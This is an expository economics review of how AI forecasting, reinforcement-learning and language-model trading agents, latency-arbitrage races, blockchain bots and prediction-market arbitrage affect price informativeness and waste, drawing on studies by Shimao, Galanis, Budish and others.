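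Shimao proves that precision falls in this way when investors first start to use a better AI, before anyone retrains. The proof assumes that the private clues are about the same thing that determines what the asset pays, and that the AI gives a clue the same weight in all circumstances. Shimao also constructs a counterexample that drops the second assumption, in which the AI relies more on clues when public figures are unusual and less when they are ordinary. Its forecasts improve, and the average precision of the price rises by 42%. A modern AI system could easily learn to adjust its weights like this, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that AI makes real prices less informative.

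### Who learns more from the price, and who learns less

The same trades can also help people. An investor who can't do the AI's analysis can still see the price, which now includes some of its conclusions. Shimao therefore divides what an observer can learn from a price into two parts:

What a limited observer learns = new facts + shared analysis

A limited observer can do only simple analysis of public records, while an advanced observer can already do everything the AI does with them and so learns only the new facts. The formula is true by definition, but the shared part can be negative because someone who knows why a price moved can sometimes learn more from it than someone who doesn't.

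To see how large these effects might be, Shimao calculated prices in an artificial market. At first, every investor's AI uses only the latest economic figures. Then 55% of the investors upgrade to an AI that also uses the three previous sets of prices, dividends and economic figures. Finally, all the investors retrain their AI on the resulting prices.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | After everyone retrains |
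|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of new information | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.07 |
| What an advanced observer learns from the price | 0.178 | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| What a limited observer learns from the price | 0.357 | 0.544 | 0.484 |
| Benefit to one investor of upgrading | 0.0233 | 0.0061 | 0.0102 |

From the first column to the last, precision falls by 16%. The advanced observer learns 13% less from the price, while the limited observer learns 36% more. The shared analysis, which is what the limited observer learns minus what the advanced observer learns, rises from 0.179 to 0.329.

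These logarithmic figures can be converted into the share of an observer's remaining uncertainty that seeing the price removes. For the advanced observer, that share falls from 30% before the upgrade to 27% after retraining. For the limited observer, it rises from 51% to 62%, though the limited observer still ends up knowing less than the advanced one.

Much of the damage comes from investors who never bought the better AI. Precision falls to 1.99 when only they retrain, but stays at about 2.27 when only the upgraders do. Because prices now contain more analysis, the investors with the simpler AI rely more on prices and less on their own clues.

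The benefit of upgrading also falls, by 56%, because an investor can get part of the analysis from the price without paying for it. The benefit remains positive, so some investors may still want the better AI if it is cheap enough.

Shimao repeated the calculation with 180 sets of assumptions. In 147 of them, the market reached a stable pattern that met the study's requirements. In all 147, the advanced observer learned less, the limited observer learned more, and the benefit of upgrading fell. Shimao also proves that all three effects can occur together in a simpler market, at least while few investors have upgraded.

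The artificial investors in these calculations always find the best possible forecast, unlike real software. Shimao therefore ran separate simulations with neural networks that had to learn from limited data. As more of them upgraded, the improvement in forecasts from seeing the price grew by 12.4% for a limited observer and shrank by 6.8% for an advanced one. The benefit of upgrading fell by 44%. These figures are averages over three training runs, and when the networks kept retraining on new data, their trading rules kept drifting. The simulations show what happens after a certain number of rounds, not where such a market would end up.

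Social value depends on which kind of observer makes the decisions. A large company considering a new factory can pay for the best analysis of public records, so it mainly needs new facts from the price, and it loses. A small supplier deciding whether to give a customer credit may have no analyst at all, and it gains. But the supplier's gain is worth no more than the cost of getting the same analysis elsewhere, and AI is making that analysis cheap, as Alexander's $8 forecast shows. Facts that never reach the market can't be replaced this way, so losing them seems the more serious effect, although Shimao doesn't add up the gains and losses to everyone involved.

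### Tests on company earnings and language models

Shimao also looked for these patterns in real data. The larger test covers 58,807 forecasts of quarterly earnings for 4,183 American companies from 2018 to 2025. Each predicts how far a company's next earnings will differ from what analysts expect. A simple statistical model used 14 facts about each company, and a more flexible model used 54. Shimao then gave both models each company's current share price, market value and return over the past month.

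This market information reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%. The simple model gained more for companies of all sizes and in seven of the eight years, all but 2019. Both improvements are very small. The richer model without current market information still forecast better than the simple model with it.

The result supports one part of the theory, that a price is more useful to someone who has done less analysis. It doesn't show that AI trading has reduced the number of new facts in prices, because Shimao had no data on which investors used AI or on what they knew privately. The two models also differ in both methods and data, so the test can't show which of these matters.

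A related test checked whether share prices already reflected the richer model's analysis. When companies announced earnings, share prices moved by about 0.43% for each unit of surprise that the richer model had missed, but by only about 0.12% for each unit that it had predicted from public records and the simple model had not. The smaller reaction could mean that investors had already traded on similar analysis, or that they thought this part of earnings mattered less. Share prices showed no detectable drift in the predicted direction during the weeks before the announcement, which weakens the first explanation.

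The second test used two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Shimao gave each model the accounts of 50 unnamed companies and an invented research note that predicted either good or bad earnings, then measured how far the model's forecast moved when the note changed. When the input included a year of share returns, GPT-5.2's forecast moved by 0.749 for each unit of change in the note and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.707, about 6% less. Without the returns, the gap between the models was about half as large.

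This is what one would expect if the newer model got more out of the public data, but the test doesn't show that better analysis is why the two models use private information differently. Both models relied on the note more, not less, when they also had the share returns. In an earlier trial with 20 other companies, most of the gap between the models remained when Shimao secretly replaced part of a company's returns with another company's. In a separate statistical check, the returns didn't improve forecasts for the 50 companies at all.

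### Agents that learn only from prices

Some AI trading agents learn only from prices and their own profits, without private information or company reports. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, presented in July 2026) analyzes reinforcement-learning traders of this kind, using mathematical proofs instead of simulations.

In each round of the model, every human trader gets an imperfect private clue about what an asset is worth, while the AI traders get none. Each AI trader learns, by trial and error, a rule for how much to buy or sell at any given price. They start with different rules and settings, but they all converge on the rule that a fully rational investor with no private information would use. The proof assumes that they keep experimenting and that a rule's success doesn't depend too heavily on what the other AI traders are doing.

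The most sophisticated humans always earn more than these agents, because they interpret prices equally well and also have a clue of their own. The agents can beat only people who trade on their own clues and ignore what they could learn from the price about everyone else's. Even then, the agents earn more only if the clues are neither too accurate nor too poor. If the clues are very accurate, these people know more than the agents can learn from the price, and if they are very poor, the price contains little for the agents to learn.

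There must also be little noise trading. In one example, 30% of the traders are humans who ignore prices, 30% are fully sophisticated humans and 40% are AI agents, and the asset's value has a standard deviation of 1. The AI agents beat the humans who ignore prices over some range of clue quality if the standard deviation of noise trading is below 0.15, but never if it is above 0.30.

Crowding reduces the agents' profits further. No single agent is large enough to move the price, but they all follow the same rule, so they want to buy at the same moment and together push up the price each pays. Dou and colleagues prove that as the number of agents grows without limit, each agent's profit falls to zero.

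The model's formulas imply that such agents add no new information to the price. Price informativeness in the model depends on how strongly people trade on their clues compared with the amount of noise trading. An agent's order depends only on the price, so anyone who knows the agent's rule and sees the price can predict the order.

The agents can still make a price easier to use. Suppose people's combined information would justify a price of $104, but they trade on it too cautiously and the price reaches only $102. Agents that have learned this pattern will buy, and enough of them will push the price to nearly $104. An expert who knows the pattern learns nothing from the change, because she would already have inferred a value of $104 from the $102 price. But a manager who takes prices at face value gets a better estimate. As with the shared analysis in Shimao's model, the benefit goes to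 the less sophisticated observer.

Once enough agents have corrected the price, no profit is left in correcting it, so falling profit in this case is a sign that the agents have succeeded. But they depend entirely on the people whose information reaches the price. If those people lost money to the agents and left, the agents would have less to learn from. This is a version of the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox about who pays for information in an efficient market.

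The results of Dou and colleagues apply best to agents that look for patterns in past prices, such as one instructed to buy "oversold" shares. Many real agents have more information than that. A language-model agent that reads news and company accounts is more like the AI in Shimao's model.

### Can language-model agents combine what they know?

An agent could add new facts to a price if its owner gave it some. But a price is most useful when it combines facts from many traders, which requires each trader to work out what the others know. Galanis tested whether language-model agents can do this.

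In each market, three agents traded a contract that paid £1 if a fictional company's profits exceeded a certain level, and nothing otherwise. The payout depended on whether sales had been high in each of three countries. Each agent received part of this information, and together they always had enough to know the payout for certain. They took turns trading with an automated market maker, which showed them in advance how far each possible trade would move the price.

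In the easiest version, each agent knows the sales in one country, and the contract pays if sales were high in at least two. Suppose sales were high in all three. The first agent knows its own country's sales were high, so the probability of payment is 75%, and it should trade until the price reaches 75p. The second agent can infer from this price that the first country's sales were high. It knows its own country's were too, so it should raise the price to £1.

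In the hardest version, each agent knows the sales in the two countries other than its own, and the contract pays only if sales were high in exactly two. Sales were again high in all three, so the right price is zero. Each agent knows that sales were high in two countries but not whether they were high in the third, so the first agent should set the price at 50p. The second agent still can't tell, and should leave the price there.

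The third agent can now work out the answer from the first two agents' prices. The first agent would have set a price of zero if it had known of two countries with low sales, and it didn't. If sales in the third country had been low, the second agent would have concluded from this that sales in its own country were high, and raised the price to £1. Since the second agent left the price at 50p, sales in the third country must have been high as well, and the contract is worthless.

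Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight language models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. There were four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Probability that the typical market gave to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | almost 100% |
| Medium | almost 100% |
| Hard | 73% |
| Very hard | 50% |

At the highest level of difficulty, the median market did no better than a coin toss, and more than 19% of markets ended with prices that implied the wrong answer was almost certain. Teams with more capable models did better on average, mainly because they made fewer of these extreme errors. More capable agents also earned more, but an agent of any given ability earned less when it traded with more capable agents.

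The agents did not do clearly better when they could post public comments, when they had more rounds of trading or when their instructions told them to plan ahead. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what had worked in the earlier ones, but this didn't help either.

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models available. They did better than the earlier models at the three easier levels but not at the hardest. At that level, prices stayed near 50% instead of moving strongly toward the wrong answer, as they had with the earlier models. A manager relying on these prices would not be misled, but would still learn nothing from them.

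These failures don't show that AI agents are worse than people at combining information. In other experiments, most people also manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know, and the human markets that Page and Siemroth studied also failed to reflect much private information. The results also don't show what the best agents can do now, because AI companies have released stronger models since April, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which Shimao tested.

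The experiment was in one respect easier than a real market, because the agents knew exactly what kind of information each of the others had, always had someone ready to trade with them, and faced no noise traders. An agent on a stock exchange has to guess whether the last seller had relevant information or just needed cash.

Where Galanis allowed public comments, the agents could have solved even the hardest version without clever reasoning if each had posted what it knew, but they mostly held back. In 99% of markets, their public comments were on average shorter than the private explanations they wrote for their trades, and had less in common with them. Galanis calls this hoarding, although a short comment can still contain the key fact. An agent that posts its information before it trades gives away the profit it could have made, so its owner has a reason to prefer an agent that keeps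 quiet.

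## Races to trade first on exchanges and blockchains

Some traders try to profit by acting first on news that everyone can see, not by knowing more than others. They usually do this through latency arbitrage, which means trading against an out-of-date price quote before its owner can withdraw it. This is an extreme case of foreknowledge, since the winner's head start may last only a hundred-thousandth of a second.

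### How a quote becomes stale

Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago. Funds that track the same index trade on exchanges in and around New York. When the futures jump by 0.1%, a market maker's offer to sell a fund at $500.00 a share is suddenly 50 cents too cheap. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send orders to buy. The exchange's computer handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If an order to buy comes first, the buyer gains 50 cents a share at the market maker's expense, and everyone else gets a notice that they were too late.

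The buyer knows nothing that the market maker doesn't, unlike the informed customer in Glosten and Milgrom's model. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the profit to the rules of the exchange. The exchange has to process one message before another, however close together they arrive, so someone can profit from public news by being first. A market maker with five equally fast rivals can expect to lose the race five times in six.

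Budish and colleagues measured this trade, between the futures and a fund, from 2005 to 2011. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds at the start and 7 at the end, but the profit from each one stayed about the same. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to capture the profit, but didn't shrink the profit as it does in most businesses. They estimated the total at roughly $75 million a year.

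### Who pays for speed

A simple version of their model shows why. Investors buy or sell a stock 900 times a day, 1,000 shares at a time, and 100 times a day public news moves the value of each share by 10 cents. One fast firm quotes prices, and the other fast firms wait for its quotes to go stale.

The quoting firm charges investors 1 cent a share, which brings in $9,000 a day. A stale quote is wrong by 10 cents a share, so whoever reaches it first keeps 9 cents after the 1-cent charge. The races are therefore also worth $9,000 a day.

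If it costs a firm $1,500 a day to stay among the fastest, there is room for six. The five that wait each win a sixth of the races, worth $1,500. The firm that quotes cancels in time in a sixth of the races and loses $7,500 in the others, which leaves it $1,500 of what it charged investors. All six just cover their costs, and none would do better by changing roles. A lower charge would make quoting less profitable than waiting, and a higher one would invite a rival to undercut it. So

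Spread paid by investors = value of the races = number of fast firms × cost of speed

The firms take money from one another in the races, but the $9,000 a day they spend on speed comes from investors. If the races stopped, competition would push the 1-cent charge down to zero, because quoting has no other cost in this model.

Better technology doesn't lower the total amount firms spend on speed. If all six firms become twice as fast for the same money, each still wins a sixth of the races, which fits the pattern in the futures data. If AI tools cut the cost of staying fast to $1,000 a day, nine firms can cover their costs instead of six, and together they still spend $9,000 a day.

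A single race illustrates the waste. Three AI trading agents each spend $9,000 on faster connections, then compete for 10,000 shares that slower traders still offer at $100 after news has raised the shares' value to $103.

| | Spending on speed | Gain or loss from trading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning agent | −$9,000 | +$30,000 | +$21,000 |
| Two losing agents together | −$18,000 | $0 | −$18,000 |
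| Slow traders | $0 | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Society | −$27,000 | $0 | −$27,000 |

Each of the three agents spent $9,000 for a one-in-three chance of winning $30,000, so its expected profit was $1,000. A fourth agent would have reduced everyone's expected winnings to $7,500, less than the cost of competing. If all three had spent only $1,000, one of them would still have won the $30,000, and society would have lost $3,000 instead of $27,000. But no agent could rely on the others to spend so little, because an agent that spent slightly more than its rivals would win.

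As with the price of a forecast, part of the $27,000 may be a transfer, because exchanges profit from selling fast data feeds and space next to their own computers.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary trade records show who won a race but not who lost, so they can't be used to measure how common races are. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's notices of failed orders and cancellations. The Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain the data. The data cover about 2.2 billion messages on the shares of 350 large British companies over 43 trading days, from August to October 2015.

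Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same moment, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner was 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after a loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange.

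Races made up 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, or 44% under a looser definition that allowed up to 3 milliseconds between messages. The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the price had moved against the winner one second later.

The winnings from races came to about 0.5 basis points of the value of all trading outside races, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Someone saving for retirement would hardly notice that amount, but a large fund might, because the average spread that traders paid was only just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues estimate from the ratio of the two that a market design without latency arbitrage, such as a batch auction, would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%.

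Races to trade first in Britain's stock market are worth an estimated £60 million a year. Scaling that up to the world's stock markets gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made markets turbulent and trading heavy, is $7 billion, but it applies the relationship found in 2015 to later trading volumes and doesn't come from new races. The races studied are now eleven years old and all took place on one exchange. The totals also leave out futures, currencies, options and government bonds, where firms race too.

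The $5 billion is the total that firms can win from races, which may be much more than the amount wasted. In the model, new firms keep entering until total spending on speed equals the total winnings. In London, six firms won 82% of the races, which suggests that entry was difficult. If so, those firms probably kept some of their winnings as profit, which is a transfer rather than waste.

The messages don't show what kind of software the traders used. A language-model agent would be far too slow to win such a race, but a customer who uses one could easily lose money to a faster firm. If the agent leaves an offer on an exchange while it reads the news, the firm can take that offer at the old price as soon as the market moves.

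### Failed attempts on a public ledger

Researchers needed a regulator's help to see failed orders in London, but anyone can look up many of the failed attempts on a blockchain. The profit there often comes from trading with an automated market maker's pool of assets. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and the token's price elsewhere rises from $100 to $103. A bot can buy 1.47 tokens from the pool for $148.89 and sell them elsewhere for $151.11. This raises the pool's price to $103, so a second bot can't profit from the same price difference. The first bot's $2.22 comes from the pool's owners. They are worse off than a market maker on an exchange because the pool can't cancel its offer before a bot trades against it.

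A bot can also profit by choosing when its trades execute relative to other people's. On Ethereum, many orders are publicly visible before they take effect. A user who spends $1,000 in the original pool should receive 9.09 tokens. A bot that sees her order can pay a higher fee to trade first. If it spends $500, it raises the price, and she receives only 8.28 tokens. Her purchase raises the price further, and the bot then sells for a profit of about $97 before fees. Traders call this a sandwich. Users can limit the damage by setting the worst price they will accept. The bot contributes nothing in return, since its two trades cancel out.

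Base and Optimism are cheaper networks that run on top of Ethereum and keep waiting orders private. This makes sandwich attacks harder, but it also prevents arbitrage bots from seeing upcoming trades. Many bots therefore guess, sending one transaction after another, each with an instruction to check prices on arrival and trade only if there is a profit. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) counted the transactions on all three networks between September 2023 and July 2025 whose only effect on the ledger was the fee.

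| | Ethereum | Optimism | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions that changed nothing | 2.6% | 24% | 37% |
| Failed attempts by trading bots, as a share of all transactions | 0.1% | 18% | 22% |
| Success rate of trading bots | 72% | 4.8% | 2% |
| Bots that made a profit, ignoring fees for failed attempts | 75% | 60% | 82% |
| Bots that made a profit after those fees | 72% | 24% | 28% |

Ethereum's figures are low partly because private services there test a bot's transaction first and forward it only if it would succeed, so much of the wasted effort is never recorded on the ledger.

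On Base, 8,813 arbitrage bots relied entirely on guessing. They paid slightly more in fees than they won, for a combined loss of 28 ether, Ethereum's currency. This is close to the race model's prediction that the cost of competing uses up the prize when anyone can enter. Arbitrage bots that also calculated some of their trades in advance made a combined profit of about 1,437 ether, or several million dollars.

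*To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) found that arbitrage bots on Base succeeded in 2% of their attempts from June 2025 to February 2026, with 21.4 million successes and 986 million failures. Bots that searched blindly for a profitable route made 23% of the successful trades, produced 95% of the failures, and used 20% of all the computation on the network. The average bot of this kind succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 43% for bots that chose a route before sending a transaction.

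Not every cheap network works this badly. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) reports a 56% success rate for the largest arbitrage bots on Arbitrum, which also runs on top of Ethereum.

The fees for failed attempts go to whoever runs the network, which makes much of that money a transfer. The social cost is the computing and storage that the attempts use and the delays they cause for other users. A full copy of Base's history takes up 9 terabytes, compared with 3.5 for Ethereum's, although Ethereum is eight years older. Much of the difference comes from ordinary use, since Base handles far more transactions. Adding capacity may not help much, because *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) predicts that failed attempts will fill a disproportionate share of any new space.

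Base has also tried shorter intervals. Until July 7, 2025, it ordered transactions in two-second blocks. It then began to confirm them in slices of a fifth of a second, which put slow, blind searches at a disadvantage but didn't end the race. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after it. The number of blind-searching bots fell from 782 to 157, but their failed attempts rose from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, because each remaining bot tried about four times as often. Some of the bots that left had already begun to leave before the change, as a boom in AI-themed tokens faded.

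Bots can compete for places in the queue even when a network doesn't sell them. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that bots rarely paid extra fees for priority, even on networks that offered it. On the fastest networks, their failed transactions clustered at the very start of each block, a sign that they were competing on speed.

Base later made each attempt more expensive by introducing a minimum fee in December 2025 and raising it in steps until February 2026. Over that period, blind searchers' share of active arbitrage bots fell from 22% to 8.4%, although their number fell only from 42 to 35. The ones that left tended to need many attempts to win small amounts.

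### Prediction markets and prices that should agree

Bots can correct a simpler kind of pricing mistake on prediction markets. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't should together cost $1. If one is on sale for 40 cents and the other for 55, a bot can buy both for 95 cents and be certain to receive $1. It has to be quick, because the first buyer takes the cheap contracts.

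*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from mistakes of this general kind on Polymarket, a large blockchain prediction market, between April 2024 and April 2025. One account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total. Some of the largest accounts traded so often that they were probably bots.

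Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, put the figure at only $1.12 million, based on 259 million trades in markets listed up to the end of 2025. They studied only events with several linked outcomes, such as an election with three candidates, but these events account for about $29 million of the earlier estimate.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Gebele and colleagues' stricter rules about what counts. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases within about an hour of each other as parts of one trade. Gebele and colleagues allowed about ten seconds for nearly all of their total, and also required evidence that the trader had converted the contracts. A trader who bought one side at noon and the other at 12:50, after its price had fallen, took a risk that paid off. The $40 million includes such cases, so it seems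 too high as a measure of riskless profit. The $1.12 million may be too low, since a trader can lock in a profit without converting the contracts.

Ordinary users' losses are easier to see on Kalshi. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups users of Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded and measures their return as profit or loss after fees, divided by the amount of money they traded.

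| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Only the heaviest traders made money as a group. Anyone with more than 5,000 trades is either watching the market constantly or using software, but speed may not be the main reason they win. They may also forecast better, or earn the spread by quoting prices to everyone else. Some of the people who traded once may have thought of their trade as a vote and not minded the loss very much.

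### What fast traders give back

Defenders of fast trading reply that the same firms supply liquidity and keep prices in line with one another. History supports the point about liquidity. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people on exchange floors. But most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms began to compete over millionths of a second. It came from letting computers quote prices, which doesn't require a race for speed.

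In the London races, the six most active firms took about 80% of the liquidity and supplied about 42% of it. Four of the six did a disproportionate share of the taking, so the defense that fast firms supply liquidity suits some of them better than others. Liquidity suppliers, including the fastest firms, lost money on average when their quotes were hit in races and made a modest profit at other times. The races therefore discourage firms from supplying liquidity.

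The argument about prices is weak on a stock exchange. Somebody has to correct the price, but society gains nothing from a race to do it first. If the winner of a typical London race had not taken part, the runner-up would have corrected the price 5 to 10 microseconds later. No manager or lender makes a decision in that time, so *D* in the social-value sum stays the same.

Arbitrage is more useful on a blockchain. A pool's price stays wrong until somebody trades, and its users buy or sell on bad terms in the meantime. Saguillo and colleagues describe arbitrage as generally beneficial for this reason, though they note a dispute over whether arbitrageurs keep too much of the value they create.

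Polymarket's design gives some idea of how much arbitrage helps align prices. In a race between candidates A, B and C, a bet against A plus a bet against B pays $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise, the same as $1 plus a bet on C. Polymarket lets traders convert the first combination into the second at once, but not the second into the first. Gebele and colleagues examined order books from April and May 2026 and found that mispricing was much rarer in the direction that traders could exploit by converting. It also seemed to disappear sooner, though the evidence for that is thinner. Traders who can convert get their money back immediately and can reuse it, instead of waiting for the election result. This supports the claim that arbitrage aligns prices. It also shows that a platform can improve its prices by making arbitrage easier, without anyone buying a faster connection.

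Even blind searching may have some use when a market is new. Two tokens launched on Base in early September 2025, and at first most other bots had not worked out how to trade them. Over the next four weeks, 504 blind-searching bots were active, and half of their arbitrage by value involved those tokens. They may have corrected some prices that nobody else was watching, but they also sent 147 million transactions that achieved nothing. By early October most of these bots had gone, and bots that planned their routes or checked only a few routes soon handled most of the arbitrage in both tokens.

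On Kalshi, the trades that moved prices most came from the people whose positions proved most accurate on average. This is good evidence that profit-seeking can improve a price. But the improvement came from better estimates rather than speed, since a trader who reached the same estimate a second later would have improved the price just as much.

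## Overinvestment in forecasting ability

Even if better estimates improve prices, traders may spend too little or too much on forecasting. They may spend too little because anyone can benefit from their research for free by looking at the price, and too much because a better forecast helps a trader win money from other traders.

### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) concludes that prices can't be perfectly informative if information costs money. If a share's price always reflected everything that anyone could find out about the company, nobody would pay for research, because they could learn the same things from the price. But if nobody did any research, the price would contain no information, and the first trader to pay for some research could make a profit. The market therefore settles into "an equilibrium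 degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough for traders to recover what they spend on the research that corrects them.

In their model, traders can learn part of what a share will pay by spending a fixed sum, and the rest is luck. The number of shares on offer also varies unpredictably, much as noise trading does, so a high price might mean good news or only a shortage of shares. Traders keep buying research until those who pay for it are no better off than those who don't. At that point,

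Uncertainty with only the price ÷ uncertainty after research = e^(2 × caution × cost of research)

Uncertainty here is measured as variance. Suppose research costs $150, a trader's caution is 0.001 per dollar, and research can remove half of the variance. The ratio is then e^0.3 (e is about 2.718), or about 1.35, so traders who see only the price face 35% more variance than those who did the research. If the price were uninformative, they would face 100% more. The price therefore gives them, for free, 65% of the reduction in variance they would have gotten from the research.

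The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. If noise trading increases, the price becomes harder to interpret, so more traders pay for research, and the price ends up as informative as before.

There may be too little research because researchers can't charge the people who learn from the price. In Dow and colleagues' example, the speculators would not have paid $200,000 for research that was worth $9 million to the company.

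Stiglitz (1981), in *Information and Capital Markets*, argued that competitive markets give only limited rewards for information of general value, and that Hirshleifer had exaggerated the rewards for useless information. If two traders learn the same news at the same time, they bid against each other until no profit is left, and both have wasted the money they spent to learn it. Everyone else can avoid losing to them by declining to trade. In Stiglitz's view, Hirshleifer's result requires one trader to have a monopoly on the news and the others to be irrational.

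Those conditions are not so rare. The winner of a speed race has a monopoly for a few microseconds, and Stiglitz attributed most stock-market trading to irrational investors and others trying to exploit their irrationality. But AI could make his example of two traders with the same news more common, since thousands of people can now ask the same language model the same question.

The paradox also assumes that an asset is worth the same to everyone. In *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Vives (2014) considered traders who value an asset differently, as a power station and a bakery might value gas. Each has a reason to research its own needs, even if the price reveals everything else it wants to know. Vives found that this incentive survives as long as the traders' valuations are not too closely correlated. A share pays the same dividend to every owner, so the paradox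 probably applies better to shares than to gas.

### Expertise as a bargaining threat

*Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) explains how firms can overspend on expertise even if they never act on what they learn from it. The model covers over-the-counter markets, such as those for many bonds and derivatives, where two firms negotiate directly.

Suppose a bond is equally likely to turn out to be worth $105 or $95 to the seller. It is worth $2 more to the buyer, perhaps because the buyer has a client who needs it. The buyer makes a single offer, which the seller can accept or refuse. If neither knows anything more, the buyer offers $100, the seller accepts, and the buyer keeps the whole $2.

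Now give the seller forecasting software that is right 60% of the time, and let the buyer know about it. After a good forecast the seller expects the bond to be worth $101, and after a bad one $99. The seller would refuse $100 after a good forecast, so the buyer has two sensible choices:

- Offer $99. The seller accepts only after a bad forecast, so the buyer gains $2 half the time, or $1 on average.
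- Offer $101. The seller always accepts, and the buyer gains $1 on average.

Glode and colleagues assume that the buyer makes the higher offer when both offers are equally good for the buyer. The software then earns the seller $1 a bond, even though the seller accepts that offer whatever the forecast is. The software's only use is to deter the buyer from offering less.

Too much expertise backfires. If the software were right 65% of the time, the buyer would have to offer $101.50 to be sure of a deal, and would keep only 50 cents. The buyer would do better to offer $98.50 and accept that half the deals will fail. The seller would gain nothing. Expertise therefore pays only up to a ceiling:

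Accuracy above 50% = half the gain from trade ÷ gap between the two values

With a $2 gain and a $10 gap, the ceiling is 10 percentage points above chance, or 60%.

Firms in these markets buy on some days and sell on others. Suppose two firms trade a million such bonds with each other every year, each buying half the time, and forecasting with 60% accuracy costs a firm $200,000 a year.

| | Rival doesn't invest | Rival invests |
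|---|---|---|
| **Firm doesn't invest** | $1.0 million each | Firm $0.5 million, rival $1.3 million |
| **Firm invests** | Firm $1.3 million, rival $0.5 million | $0.8 million each |

Investing in the software makes a firm $300,000 better off whatever its rival does, so both invest. Each then gains as a seller exactly what it loses as a buyer, and both are $200,000 poorer than if neither had invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises as long as the software costs less than $500,000.

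Firms that can choose any level of accuracy will go all the way to the ceiling if

Cost of the last unit of accuracy ≤ ½ × gap between the two values

In the example, each percentage point is worth $50,000 a year to a firm. If the last few points each cost more than that, the firm stops investing sooner.

### When expertise stops useful trades

So far, the only waste is the $400,000 that the firms spend. A larger loss can follow when markets become volatile. Suppose bad news widens the range of possible values, so that the bond will be worth $107.50 or $92.50. The same software now moves the seller's estimate to $101.50 or $98.50. The buyer prefers to offer $98.50, and half the trades fail even though each would have produced a $2 gain. In the social-value sum, *R* now falls in addition to *C* rising.

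The firms could have prevented this by buying software with no more than about 57% accuracy, the ceiling in the volatile period, but they don't if such periods are rare enough. If the software's cost rises with the square of its accuracy above chance, firms in this example still choose 60% as long as fewer than about 8% of periods are volatile. In Glode and colleagues' own example, which covers many rounds of trading, the limit is around 15% for a jump in volatility of the same size.

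A firm can switch off an AI system more easily than it can lay off a department of analysts, but that might not help, because a buyer cannot check that the seller's software is off.

Glode and colleagues point to the failure of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998 and the later crisis in mortgage securities. In both cases, firms had built up expertise in complicated assets before a shock made the assets' value much less certain and trading nearly stopped. Finance firms also tend to lay off professionals after a crisis, even though uncertainty might be expected to make experts more valuable. These cases fit the model, but a shortage of cash among lenders could also explain much of what happened.

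The model assumes that expertise has no social value, but better valuation might help firms share risk or make prices more informative. The model therefore can't establish how much real spending is wasteful. Adding other income from expertise to the model strengthens firms' incentive to invest, and they may then exceed the ceiling even in calm markets. The model also leaves out reputation, which could make firms bargain more fairly or more toughly. It barely applies to a household's agent buying shares in a brokerage app, since nobody adjusts an offer because of that agent's expertise.

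### How much of the last dollar reaches society

*The Social Value of Financial Expertise* (Kurlat, 2019) develops a way to estimate how much society gains when a firm earns one more dollar from expertise. In its model, people want to sell assets to banks. The owners know whether their assets are good or worthless, but the banks can't always tell. Banks therefore pay less for everything, and some owners of good assets refuse to sell.

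If a bank becomes more expert, it buys fewer worthless assets and earns more. It also buys more good assets with the same money, which raises the price and persuades a few more of their owners to sell. Society gains only from those additional sales. The ratio of the social gain to the private gain is

*r* = *η* × (1 − (1 − *f*) ÷ *α*)

Here *f* is the share of purchased assets that turn out bad, and *α* is what banks get back for each dollar they invest. The price of a good asset, as a fraction of its value to a bank, is (1 − *f*) ÷ *α*. The rest of the value is what society loses when a reluctant owner doesn't sell. The last quantity, *η*, is the percentage increase in sales of good assets when banks have 1% more money to invest.

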